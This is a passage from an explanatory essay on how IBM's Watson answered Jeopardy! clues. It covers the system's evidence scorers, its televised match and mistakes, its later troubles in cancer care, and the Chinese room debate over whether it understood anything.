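More than 50 scoring programs then assessed the evidence. One counted the words that the clue and passage share and gave rare words more weight, because a shared "pardoned" is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared "on". Another measured the longest similar stretch of text, here the date, using a method first developed for comparing molecular sequences. Both gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, because the passage has the same words in the same order whichever man is the candidate. Word order even favours Ford, the wrong answer, since "He"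 comes before "pardoned" in the clue and "Ford" comes before it in the passage.

A scorer that compared logical forms separated the two men. A logical form is a graph whose points are the words of a sentence and whose links are the grammatical or semantic relations between them. *Structure Mapping for Jeopardy! Clues* (Murdock, 2011) describes how the scorer compared a clue with a passage. The scorer first paired the focus of the clue with the candidate in the passage, then worked outwards from that pair, matching further words wherever the links also agreed. Each matched word added to the score, and rare words added more.

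Pairing "He" with Nixon makes the next link agree, because both are the object of the pardoning, and the match can extend to the date. Nixon scored higher than Ford because Ford did the pardoning, so that link is wrong when "He" is paired with him. The scorer also had some hand-written patterns for relations such as authorship, so it could match "He wrote Utopia" with "Thomas More, author of Utopia".

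The logical-form scorer has a narrow but real grasp of structure, since its score depends on who did what to whom. But Murdock reported that it improved the accuracy of the full Watson by less than half of one per cent. The gain was probably small because a large text collection often states a fact in several ways, and if one passage happens to be worded like the clue, cruder scorers can find the answer too. The word-counting scorers helped more than the logical-form scorer in a stripped-down version of Watson, but less in the full system, where the easy gains from shared words had already been made.

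### Argentina against Bolivia

Other scorers checked candidates against facts about the world. One clue asked who started work as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, and Watson's two strongest candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A scorer that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Geographical scorers used stored data about location, borders and direction, so Beijing scored higher than Sydney when a clue asked for an Asian city.

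Watson's scorers gave conflicting results for the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country". Chile borders both Argentina and Bolivia, so checking that a candidate is a country, or even a neighbour of Chile, does not settle the answer. Simple search scores favoured Bolivia because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile, and a system that relied on association alone would be expected to choose it. Watson still ranked Argentina, the correct answer, higher. Argentina scored better on geography, on how well the grammar of supporting passages matched the clue, and on the reliability of the sources, and together these scores outweighed Bolivia's popularity.

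*Building Watson* presents the Nixon and Chile clues as illustrations. They show that the scorers could correct a misleading association, but not how often they did. Evidence on how often the scorers did this comes from tests in which the team removed parts of the system.

### From scores to the buzzer

Before ranking the candidates, Watson merged those that referred to the same thing, so that "Richard Nixon" and "Richard M. Nixon" were not ranked as separate answers. It combined their scores because versions of a name often appear in different passages, with different kinds of support.

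By then Watson might have hundreds of thousands of scores for a single clue. The team ran the system on old clues with known answers, more than 14,000 of them in a full training run, and a learning program, rather than a programmer, adjusted the weight of each score until right answers tended to rank first. The team trained separate models for different kinds of clue, because a score that helps with a factual clue may be useless for a rhyming puzzle. Each candidate answer ended up with a confidence, an estimate of the probability that it was right.

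Watson decided whether to buzz based mainly on its confidence in its best candidate answer, but also on the state of the game. A contestant who is far behind near the end has good reason to risk a doubtful answer. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes buzzing as one of four kinds of strategic decision, along with choosing the next clue and placing two kinds of bet. The IBM team built a simulator of the game and tuned these decisions by playing large numbers of simulated games. This part of Watson resembles a game-playing program and does not involve language, but it could affect who won.

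### What stored text contributed

An older IBM system, PIQUANT, is evidence against the idea that Watson won because it had so much text on its disks. Four people had worked on PIQUANT for six years, and it had placed among the top three to five systems in the question-answering contest of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an American research programme. IBM's team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and gave it 500 randomly chosen clues with no time limit. Its text collection contained the answers to more than 90 per cent of them, but it got only 13 per cent right. Even on the 5 per cent of clues where it was most confident, it was right less than half the time.

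The test has two weaknesses. The text contained the answers but did not always connect them with the facts in the clue, and the team admitted that more tuning would have improved PIQUANT. But OpenEphyra, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, also scored below 15 per cent on *Jeopardy!* clues after answering 45 per cent of a set of TREC questions correctly, so storing the answers was clearly far from enough.

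Watson's own store of text was also smaller than the phrase "brute force" suggests. The team decided against using a copy of the whole web, partly because searching it would have needed too much hardware and partly because earlier experiments had shown that adding text indiscriminately could make a system worse. In *Textual resource acquisition and engineering*, Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues reported that Watson got 59 per cent of clues right using only Wikipedia, which took up 13 gigabytes. They added other sources one at a time and kept each only if it gained more correct candidate answers than it lost.

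How the team organised the text also mattered. For example, they made a separate document for each of Shakespeare's characters, with the character's name as the title and all of that character's lines as the contents, so that a search for a quoted line could return the speaker's name. Ordinary passage search of Wikipedia included the right answer among its candidates for 64.7 per cent of clues. Using the article titles as well raised this to 77.1 per cent with the same text.

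### What computing power contributed

Early versions of Watson ran on one processor and took two hours to answer a clue. Spread over about 2,500 processor cores, the system took three to five seconds. Two hours of work divided perfectly among 2,500 cores would take 2.9 seconds, and Watson came close to that because it could score each candidate answer separately. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) later gave the single-processor time as 20 to 30 minutes for an average clue and nearly two hours for the slowest. The match version ran on more than 2,800 cores and averaged about three seconds, according to the Computing Community Consortium's report of a talk by Ferrucci.

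The parallel hardware therefore made Watson faster. A single processor running the same program would have reached the same answers, but long after another contestant had buzzed. The development history supports this: at the end of 2008, when Watson still took two hours per clue on one processor, it already had about 70 per cent precision when answering 70 per cent of clues. By 2010 its precision at that level had reached about 85 per cent. In Deep Blue, by contrast, faster hardware let the machine look further ahead and so choose different moves. Speed still mattered to Watson's methods, though, because without the parallel hardware the team would have had to drop much of the scoring to answer in time.

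Computing power also affected accuracy through the experiments the team ran while developing Watson. In three years the team ran more than 5,500 experiments, averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each. The total was about 11 million processor-hours, or about 1,250 years on one processor. Brown and colleagues put the final number of experiments at over 7,000. In a typical experiment, the team changed part of the system, ran it on several thousand clues, and kept the change if the whole system did better.

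The team needed such large tests because most changes had small effects, and with a few thousand clues they could reliably detect only differences of about half a percentage point or more. They also used the experiments to decide which problems to ignore. One clue concerns the knight in *Ivanhoe* whose father disinherits him "because of his love for her", and the answer is Rowena. A human reader immediately takes "her" as the focus, but Watson's analysis could just as easily choose "his" and look for a man. The researchers found that such clues were extremely rare and left the fault in place. They were trying to raise their score on one kind of quiz, so a gap in Watson's handling of English mattered to them only if it made Watson miss enough clues.

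Few of Watson's methods were new. Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose earlier question-answering system influenced Watson, said in *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) that "pretty much everything" in Watson already existed by the middle of a government research programme that started in 2003. He thought IBM had implemented the methods far better than anyone else, and that Watson's most important ability was judging candidate answers against one another.

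### Association and structured knowledge

Much of Watson relied on statistical association. The search engines ranked texts mainly by the words they shared with the clue, and several scorers compared words while ignoring how they were related. One search used statistics that IBM had extracted from a huge body of text, including which things writers most often describe as examples of a given type. The ordinary searches failed on a clue about a pair of sense organs that a sea horse can move independently, because the fact was obscure. Eyes were the third most common example of a sense organ in the statistics, so Watson had the right candidate without finding anything about sea horses.

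The learned ranking is also association, but it links patterns of scores, not words, with right answers. An early version of Watson shows how badly association could go wrong. In the category *New York Times* headlines, the clue was that an exclamation point was warranted for the "end of" this in 1918. Watson answered "a sentence" instead of World War I, which led the team to give more weight to dates.

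Watson also used structured knowledge, meaning facts stored in a fixed form, such as a database entry recording that an actor appeared in a film. For the clue "Robert Redford and Paul Newman starred in this depression-era grifter flick", it could recognise the relation between actor and film, look up each man's films, and find *The Sting* in both lists. In 2010 this kind of direct lookup could answer fewer than 2 per cent of clues. Chu-Carroll and colleagues later measured 3.5 per cent, close to the roughly 4 per cent they expected. The 20 most common relations appeared in about 11 per cent of clues. Watson detected about 60 per cent of those, matched about 80 per cent of the names to database entries, and had the necessary data for about 80 per cent of the relations (0.11 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.04). The main limit was Watson's ability to turn English into a database query, so larger databases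 alone would have helped little.

Structured knowledge helped Watson more in checking candidate answers than in generating them. Sixteen scorers, many using databases or dictionaries of categories, tested whether a candidate was of the right type, and removing them all lowered accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points. A scorer for geographical relations raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the clues to which it applied.

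Brown and colleagues also removed all 50 evidence scorers at once. The table shows the share of clues that this and other versions of the system would get right if they answered every one. The figures come from different random samples of clues, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

| System | Clues right | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, adapted for four weeks | 13% | Ferrucci and colleagues |
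| Watson without its evidence scorers | 50.0% | Brown and colleagues |
| Watson with one ordinary passage search | 54.9% | Chu-Carroll and colleagues |
| Watson with Wikipedia as its only text | 59.0% | Chu-Carroll and colleagues |
| Full Watson | 71.1% | Brown and colleagues |

Removing any one evidence scorer lowered Watson's accuracy by less than one point, while removing all of them lowered it by 21. Brown and colleagues compared Watson to a suspension bridge in which no single cable is indispensable. Replacing the final ranking with a very simple one lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. These tests don't show how much of Watson's success came from association and how much from structure, because the 50 scorers included both kinds and often overlapped. They do show that no single trick, database or algorithm accounts for the result.

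"Brute-force search" describes Watson poorly. Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions a second, while Watson considered a few hundred answers to a clue and spent most of its computing on examining about 100 of them in detail. "Statistical association" describes more of Watson, but leaves out the parser, the date and geography checks, and the logical forms. If "understanding" means reliable performance, the word fits Watson well within the limits of the quiz. If it means an internal grasp of structure, it fits some parts of the system on some clues. Watson could represent the fact that Nixon received the pardon, but it had no general model of presidents, pardons or politics from which to work out the answer. Accuracy figures are not evidence either way on whether the words meant anything to Watson, a question philosophers took up after the match.

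In 2010 the team also tested Watson on TREC questions, which are worded more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues. Without any changes, Watson got 51 per cent right, which was already better than PIQUANT had done on TREC, the contest it was designed for. Watson's score rose to 67 per cent after the team added components for TREC and retrained the ranking. This is some evidence that the methods worked outside the quiz show, though both tests consist of short factual questions, and part of Watson's skill depended on weights fitted to one kind of question.

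In *Explaining Watson*, Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss (2015) thought that the published papers explained how Watson works but not why it works. They observed that it used almost every tool computational linguists had developed, but nearly abandoned their usual aim of working out what a sentence means before answering it. They knew of no other group that had reproduced its accuracy. They also asked how much its success depended on data, since Watson's developers had some 200,000 old clues with answers and used about 50,000 of them for training and testing. If a version trained on a few hundred clues did almost as well, its success would depend much less on the habits of the people who write *Jeopardy!* clues.

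## Watson's results, mistakes and later uses

Before Watson appeared on television, it played 128 practice games against former *Jeopardy!* contestants in a replica of the studio at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. The show's producers supplied clues from episodes taped but not yet broadcast, so no contestant could have seen them. Tesauro and colleagues reported that Watson won 47 of 73 games (64 per cent) against ordinary contestants between October 2009 and March 2010. In autumn 2010 an improved version won 39 of 55 (71 per cent) against players who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions.

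These games are better evidence of Watson's ability than the televised match, which lasted only two games. Ferrucci and colleagues warned before the match that one or two games cannot measure how well a system answers questions, because a few large bets can decide the result.

### The televised match

Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, who has won more money on the show than anyone else. They recorded the match in January 2011, and it aired over three evenings in February. The New York Times reporter John Markoff (2011) gave the scores in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, and the figures for game 2 can be calculated from them by subtraction.

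| | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through game 1 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| End of game 1 | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Game 2 alone | $41,413 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
| Match total | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

Game 2 was closer than the totals suggest. Jennings led for most of it, according to TV Insider's *On ‘Jeopardy!’ 15 Years Ago, IBM’s Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings*. Markoff thought Watson secured victory only when it found the last Daily Double. Each game has three of these hidden clues, and only the player who picks one may answer it, after placing a bet. Watson got this one wrong, but finding it kept Jennings from using it to catch up. Watson searched for Daily Doubles by estimating the chance that each square hid one, using records of about 3,000 past episodes, though Markoff put this find down to luck.

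Watson also bet precisely, which required no grasp of language. Each game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue on which the players bet in secret after seeing only its category. Before Final Jeopardy in game 2, Watson had $23,440 and Jennings had $18,200. Watson bet $17,973, so it would have won the match by $41,201 to $41,200 even if it had been wrong and Jennings had bet everything and been right.

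IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out some kinds of clues, so Watson did not have to name a B-52 bomber from a photograph, for example, or follow the host's spoken instructions to split "Vain" into the postal abbreviations for Virginia and Indiana. Watson also received the clues as text. Ferrucci said in PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011) that his team had trained speech recognition on the voice of the host, Alex Trebek, but left it out because mishearings would have made the results harder to interpret. Watson's win was therefore on written clues that need no extra explanation, which are most of the clues on the show.

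### How much the buzzer helped

Inside Science explained that Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on to open the buzzers, and could press the button within 10 milliseconds if it was very confident. People can match that speed only by anticipating the light, which risks a lockout. In the second half of game 1, Watson was first to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues.

Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two of the show's best players all tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if all three were equally quick. They also estimated that the ten best players in their records tried to answer about 85 per cent of clues and were right on about 91 per cent of those. The version of Watson that Ferrucci and colleagues described in 2010 was right about 85 per cent of the time when it answered 70 per cent of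 the clues. Watson improved before the match, but these figures suggest that its opponents knew at least as many answers as it did.

The same estimates give a rough idea of how much Watson's speed on the buzzer helped it. Against two such opponents, the 2010 version would get the first chance to answer a little over a quarter of the clues if all three players were equally quick, and about half with its estimated speed advantage.

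Ferrucci replied that speed helps only a player who knows when it has the right answer, and that Jennings had won his 74 games partly by beating his opponents to the buzzer. He was right that a player who buzzed quickly with poor answers would only lose money faster. Buzzer speed explains much of Watson's winning margin but not its ability to answer, so it doesn't support either side in the dispute about understanding.

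The human players had a smaller advantage of their own, because they could hear one another's wrong answers, while Watson had no access to what its opponents said. A wrong answer sometimes gives away the right one. If the answer is a New Jersey university and "Princeton" is wrong, it is almost certainly Rutgers.

### Toronto

The last clue of game 1, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city with one airport named after a World War II hero and a smaller one named after a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

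The question marks indicated low confidence. Watson gave Toronto 14 per cent and Chicago 11 per cent, so it would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue. Every contestant must answer in Final Jeopardy, but Watson had bet only $947.

Ferrucci explained that category names on *Jeopardy!* are poor guides to the type of answer. Past answers under "U.S. Cities" included shuffleboard, the Erie Canal and the Emerald City. Watson's training therefore gave the category little weight, and Watson found more wartime evidence connected with Toronto's Lester Pearson airport than with Chicago's airports. When the team reworded the clue to begin "This U.S. city", Watson put Chicago first, with higher confidence.

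A sceptical blog post in The New Atlantis (2011), a magazine about technology and society, rejected this explanation. The blogger wrote that anyone who knows Toronto's airports also knows that the city is not in the United States. When a reader repeated IBM's explanation, the blogger answered that the category "U.S. Cities" plainly does restrict the answer in a Final Jeopardy clue.

The old clues suggest how a person can tell whether the category is essential. The shuffleboard clue includes the phrase "this game", which gives the type of answer, so the category only adds context. The airport clue has only "its", so the reader needs the category to know what "its" refers to. People see this without instruction. Watson had learned how much category names usually help, and it applied that general estimate to a clue where the category was essential.

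Watson could find the answer when IBM reworded the clue to state the answer's type. This does not show that Watson understood the phrase "U.S. city", because the new words also gave its searches and scorers more to match. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Sean Kelly used the mistake to argue more broadly that Watson had no sense of what is relevant.

### Answers of the wrong kind

Toronto was one of several Watson answers that did not fit the category. Under "Name the Decade", one clue mentioned the life sentence given to the war criminal Klaus Barbie and the first conviction based on DNA, and none of Watson's three best answers was a decade. Under "Computer Keys", a clue described a loose dress, and Watson answered "chemise" instead of "shift". For a clue about where the heart proverbially is, its best answer was "Home Is Where the Heart Is", though it did not buzz. None of these clues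 has a word for the type of answer, which Ferrucci and colleagues had found to be true of about 12 per cent of clues.

Jennings also missed the clue about the dress. He said "A", thinking of an A-line skirt. His answer was a computer key, as the category required, but it didn't fit the dress described. Watson had named a suitable dress but ignored the category. This supports the view that Watson worked largely by association, because a system that links descriptions to names will tend to make that kind of mistake, while a person who understands what kind of answer is required will tend to fail as Jennings did.

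Watson made a different sort of mistake on a clue in the category "Olympic Oddities", which asked for the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904. Eyser had a wooden leg. Jennings guessed that he was missing a hand, and Watson then answered "What is a leg?" Ferrucci thought the word "oddity" caused the mistake. In eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies* (2011), he said Watson "wouldn't know that a missing leg is odder than anything else". In *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (2011), the MIT researcher Henry Lieberman explained why reading more text might not fix this. People seldom write down what is normal, so a system that learns from text cannot tell whether a writer recorded a fact because it was true or because it was strange.

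Watson's answer about Eyser is the clearest evidence in the match that it did not understand the subject. Its texts connected Eyser with a leg, but it lacked the general knowledge of the human body needed to recognize that having a leg is ordinary and missing one is unusual.

Trebek at first accepted Watson's answer, "a leg". If a person had said it straight after Jennings's "missing a hand", it would have been a correction, short for "missing a leg". The producers overruled Trebek because Watson could not have heard Jennings and so could not have meant that. They judged the answer by the process that produced it, as Ned Block thought people should judge intelligence.

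### Right answers in second place

Watson's display showed viewers its three best answers and its confidence in each. These figures, collected from PBS, The New Atlantis and eWeek, show that Watson often found the right answer but ranked another above it.

| What the clue wanted | Watson's first choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A U.S. city with two wartime airport names | Toronto, 14% | Chicago, 11% |
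| The killer of Severus Snape and others | Harry Potter, 37% | Voldemort, 20% |
| Where the Schengen Agreement removes controls | passport, 33% | border, 14% |
| Entering a private place to listen secretly | eavesdropper, 79% | eavesdropping, 49% |
| A book that *The New Yorker* reviewed in 1959 | Dorothy Parker, 14% | *The Elements of Style*, 10% |

Watson's wrong first choices are what one would expect from a system that works by association. Harry Potter's name appears near those of Voldemort's victims more often than anyone else's, and Dorothy Parker wrote for *The New Yorker*. But these examples come mostly from a critic who was collecting failures, and in several cases Watson did not buzz, because its confidence was rightly low. The New Atlantis's blogger suggested that a person allowed to see Watson's list of candidate answers would be unbeatable, since anyone moderately educated can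 see at once which ones make no sense. If so, Watson was good at finding and weighing possible answers but lacked the ability to reject an absurd one outright.

Some of Watson's best-known mistakes are much weaker evidence about understanding. Asked for the decade that introduced the Oreo biscuit and the modern crossword, Jennings said "the twenties", and Watson then said "1920s". Trebek pointed out that Jennings had just said that. The New Atlantis's blogger called it an error in "worldly logic", but a reader objected that Watson had no access to Jennings's answer, so it could not have repeated the answer because it failed to see that "the twenties" and "1920s" are the same. The blogger conceded this, but replied that it still mattered that Watson had so little idea of what was going on in the game.

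The objection is correct, and the mistake shows more about the team's planning than about Watson's handling of English. Chris Welty, one of the IBM researchers, said in CultureMap Houston's *What Is Banter?* that the team had left out other players' wrong answers because "We just didn't think it would ever happen." Jennings had also chosen the 1920s instead of the 1910s, so that error cannot show that Watson worked differently from a person. Watson's listing of "Steve Wynn" and "Stephen A. Wynn" as separate answers also shows little, because it was a fault in the step that merges different names for the same thing.

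### Wolfram's search-engine test

Three weeks before the broadcast, Stephen Wolfram asked in *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha* how well an ordinary search engine would do at *Jeopardy!*. His staff took a random sample of the roughly 200,000 clues the show had aired and typed each into several search engines, leaving out websites about *Jeopardy!*. They checked whether the right answer appeared in the titles and short extracts on the first page of results, and whether it appeared anywhere in the top result when they opened it.

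Fox News (2011) reported from his charts that the answer was on Google's first page of results for 69 per cent of the clues and in the top document for 66 per cent. For Bing, the figures were 63 and 65 per cent. The top-document figure can be higher because a full document contains text that the short extracts on the results page leave out.

Critics took the result to mean that Watson was little more than a search engine. The New Atlantis's blogger wrote that, once the right page is on the screen, only "a little" language processing remains. Wolfram was more careful, noting that his method found pages where the answer should appear but did not pick out the answer. When his staff took the title of the first result as the answer, they were right only about 20 per cent of the time. A contestant who did this on every clue would give about four wrong answers for each right one and finish with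 a large negative score.

Google's 69 per cent is therefore more comparable to the 87 per cent of clues for which Watson's several hundred candidate answers included the right one. It cannot be compared with Watson's 71 per cent, which counts exact answers. The 20 per cent is closer to a fair comparison, and Watson got 59 per cent with only Wikipedia as its text, while Google searched the whole web.

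Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM had run a similar experiment comparing two systems. One was a simple system that used the titles of documents found by text search as its answers and the search engine's scores as its confidence. The other looked up the names in a clue in a database. The search system got more clues right overall, but its scores barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could not have used them to decide when to buzz. The database system's confidence was more reliable when it recognised the names, but its precision fell quickly when it had to answer more clues.

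These tests support part of the case for scale. For about two-thirds of clues, matching words against a very large store of text finds a page containing the answer, without any understanding of the question. The tests also show that the hard part of the quiz is choosing one answer from the page and judging whether to trust it. More text does not solve that problem, and Watson's designers put most of their work into it.

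Wolfram had a commercial interest in the comparison because his company had launched a rival product, Wolfram Alpha. It turns a question into a precise internal form and computes the answer from data that people have checked. He wrote that in a sense it "fully understands every answer it gives", meaning that it works from this exact form and not from statistical matches. He also reported that it had information on about three-quarters of the people, places and things in *Jeopardy!* questions, but he gave no score for it on the clues. His interest does not affect the search figures, which anyone could have checked, but it is a reason to be wary of his contrast between matching and understanding.

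### Other factual questions

The DeepQA design carried over to a different set of questions. In 2008 IBM's team worked with Carnegie Mellon University to test the system on TREC questions. Without changes it got about 35 per cent right, compared with more than half of *Jeopardy!* clues at the time. The researchers then spent a few weeks adding parts that recognise TREC's types of answer, taken from two older systems, PIQUANT and OpenEphyra. They also retrained the final ranking on TREC questions, so that the program could relearn how much each score should count. Accuracy rose above 60 per cent, while neither of the older systems, both designed for TREC, had reached 50.

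By 2010 the unadapted score had risen from 35 to 51 per cent, and the adapted one to 67, although the researchers had spent the intervening time working on *Jeopardy!*. This is good evidence that much of their work was useful for factual questions in general. But Watson still needed people to supply new parts and a set of questions with known answers to perform at its best, whereas an expert quiz player could have started on the plainer TREC questions at once.

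### Watson in cancer care

IBM presented the win as the beginning of a business. It planned to announce a physician's assistant the day after the final broadcast. The assistant, developed with Columbia University and the University of Maryland, might be available in 18 months. Four years later, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* found that the expected revolution in medicine had not happened. In 2022 IBM sold its health business, on which it had spent about $4 billion, for about $1 billion.

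The best-known failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. From 2012 the hospital worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was supposed to read patients' records, suggest treatment and match patients with clinical trials. The hospital suspended the project in late 2016. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that auditors had found $62.1 million in spending and breaches of the university's purchasing rules. Because the audit reviewed procurement, it is strong evidence of bad management but almost no evidence about whether the system gave good advice.

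A second product, Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals in several countries. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that the system could take in medical studies, guidelines and doctors' notes. Its recommendations, however, came entirely from training in which doctors showed it how they would treat particular kinds of patient, not from its own analysis of that material. IBM had published no scientific papers on how the product affected doctors or patients. In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and traced the problem to training on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones.

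Watson's rate of agreement with doctors does not show whether its advice was good. If doctors have trained a system to make their choices, its agreement with them shows that the training worked, and a shared mistake counts as a success. The University of North Carolina instead used Watson to search for genes that might guide a patient's treatment. Diagnostics World (2017) reported that in about 25 or 30 patients Watson flagged a gene that others had not classified as useful, and the human team agreed about 85 per cent of the time. The sample was small, and the team had already seen the suggestions it was judging. Still, Watson found something the doctors had missed. The task resembled the quiz in that Watson had to find a name in a large literature and show the evidence for it.

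Choosing a treatment is much less like the quiz. Members of the Watson team acknowledged this in *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), which presents a method they built because some important applications involve questions that a single stored fact cannot answer. Watson had become good at *Jeopardy!* because its team tested every change on tens of thousands of old clues, each with one undisputed answer. No such collection exists for cancer treatment, where specialists disagree about hard cases and the results of a decision may take years to appear, so this way of improving Watson was of little use there.

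The failure of the Watson product that hospitals bought is weak evidence about how the original machine answered clues. The product differed a good deal from the machine that had played Jennings and Rutter, and poor data, weak management and commercial haste could have made even a much better system fail. Current and former IBM managers told the New York Times in 2021 that the company had gone wrong early by choosing large, difficult projects that would bring acclaim and revenue.

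Watson for Oncology's reliance on training by doctors tells us more about whether it understood medicine. IBM had promoted Watson as a machine that could read the medical literature and give advice based on it. A newly qualified doctor learns from guidelines and a limited number of cases, then works out how they apply to a patient who fits none of them exactly. Watson for Oncology had the guidelines and the studies, but doctors still had to give it the answers. Watson's methods for matching a clue with a passage could find a name, but they did not produce a model of disease and treatment that a system could use to work out what to do.

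## The argument over whether Watson understood

Within days of Watson's win, philosophers, linguists and AI researchers were arguing over whether a machine that answers questions this well must know what the questions mean. Hardly anyone disputed the scores. The best-known sceptics used arguments that were more than thirty years old.

### Searle's room and Watson

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Schank's program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so, because programmers had given it an outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called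 "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook. The rules tell him which Chinese shapes to hand out when he receives certain others. Unknown to him, the batches are a restaurant outline, a story and some questions, and the shapes he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. People also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well because he knows what the words mean. The argument runs:

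1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. A person can carry out the same manipulations without understanding what any of the symbols mean.
3. Therefore running a program, however good its answers, is not enough for understanding.

Searle used "understanding" in its most demanding sense, in which words mean something to their user. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English and German less well than French. But he held that the computer's understanding was zero, the same as a car's.

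In February 2011 Searle applied his Chinese room argument to Watson in a Wall Street Journal column headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" He compared Watson's database to the boxes of Chinese symbols, its program to the instruction book and the computer to the man in the room. Searle wrote that "symbols are not meanings" and concluded that Watson had no way to get from symbols to what they stand for. In *Just FYI*, the blogger Brad Warthen reprinted long extracts from the column.

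The comparison with the man in Searle's Chinese room applies to Watson even though Watson learned its weights from old clues, while the man follows rules that somebody wrote. Once training is over, using the weights means multiplying scores by stored numbers and adding the results, which a person could do on paper. One processor took up to two hours to answer a clue, and if it performed a billion steps a second, a person doing one step a second would need about 230,000 years to do the same work. Searle could fairly answer that speed has nothing to do with meaning. Still, most readers feel sure that nobody in the room understands Chinese because they picture a man with a book, and that picture is a poor guide to a process with trillions of steps.

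Searle's Chinese room argument cannot explain why Watson won. Searle wrote that nothing in it depended on the details of Schank's programs and that it applied equally to ELIZA and to any other computer simulation of the mind. If it is sound, then Watson, the older IBM system that got 13 per cent of the clues right, and an imaginary system that never misses a clue all lack understanding. Watson's mistakes and its victory are therefore not evidence for or against the argument. The argument does not favour the brute-force explanation either, because a program with a detailed model of presidents, pardons and politics would also be manipulating symbols.

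### Replies to the room

Searle had presented the example at several universities and collected objections. At Berkeley he heard the systems reply, that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the boxes of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

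The AI pioneer John McCarthy replied to this in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the memorised process Dr. Jekyll, after the two characters who share a body in Stevenson's story. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. On this view, asking the man what he understands does not tell us whether the process understands Chinese.

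Searle had expected this kind of argument. He wrote that when the man memorises the rules, the part of him that handles English knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". He added that if taking in information and putting it out were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

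Searle's comparison with a stomach is the weaker of these two points. The room's answers change in the right way when the story changes, while nothing in a stomach tracks a story. Searle replied that only outsiders see information in the Chinese symbols, but this assumes that the process itself understands nothing, which McCarthy denied.

An older example shows what each side relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a chess program that Turing wrote for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. The person need not know that the symbols stand for chess moves. Someone who memorised a strong program like this and won games with it would truthfully deny knowing how to play chess, even though a process in their head was choosing good moves. So a process can have an ability that the person running it knows nothing about, but it doesn't follow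 that the process attaches any meaning to a bishop.

The same entry describes how the philosopher David Cole reversed Searle's example by imagining that each neuron in his brain was conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that they jointly understood English, and they would be wrong. Searle's main support is that it seems absurd for a system to understand Chinese when the man inside it does not. Cole's case weakens that support, though it does not prove that the room understands Chinese. Searle's room does show that a person can run a program without coming to understand what it is about.

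Supporters of the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, to connect its symbols with the things they stand for. Watson is an extreme example of a computer without such connections, since it had no camera or microphone and received its clues as text. Searle observed that these critics had conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. He also denied that the robot would help. If he sat in a room inside it, some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera and some he sent out would move the legs, but he would not know this and would go on matching shapes.

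As an argument about meaning, Searle's answer to the robot reply has the same strength and weakness as his example of the man who memorises the rules. The robot reply also matters in practice, because a machine that had seen many people might have avoided Watson's mistake about the gymnast George Eyser's leg. For Searle, this would improve the machine's answers without giving it any understanding.

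Searle denied that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. He did not claim that machines cannot think. He called the brain a machine, and he thought it an empirical question whether some other material could do what neurons do.

### A bigger steamroller

While the match was still on the air, Make's *IBM's Watson vs Humans, Noam Chomsky, Stephen Wolfram* reprinted a short exchange in which the linguist Noam Chomsky said he was "not impressed by a bigger steamroller". When the interviewer wrongly objected that Watson understood spoken language, Chomsky answered that Watson "understands nothing". He said a lot of work in AI impressed him, "but not these devices to sell computers".

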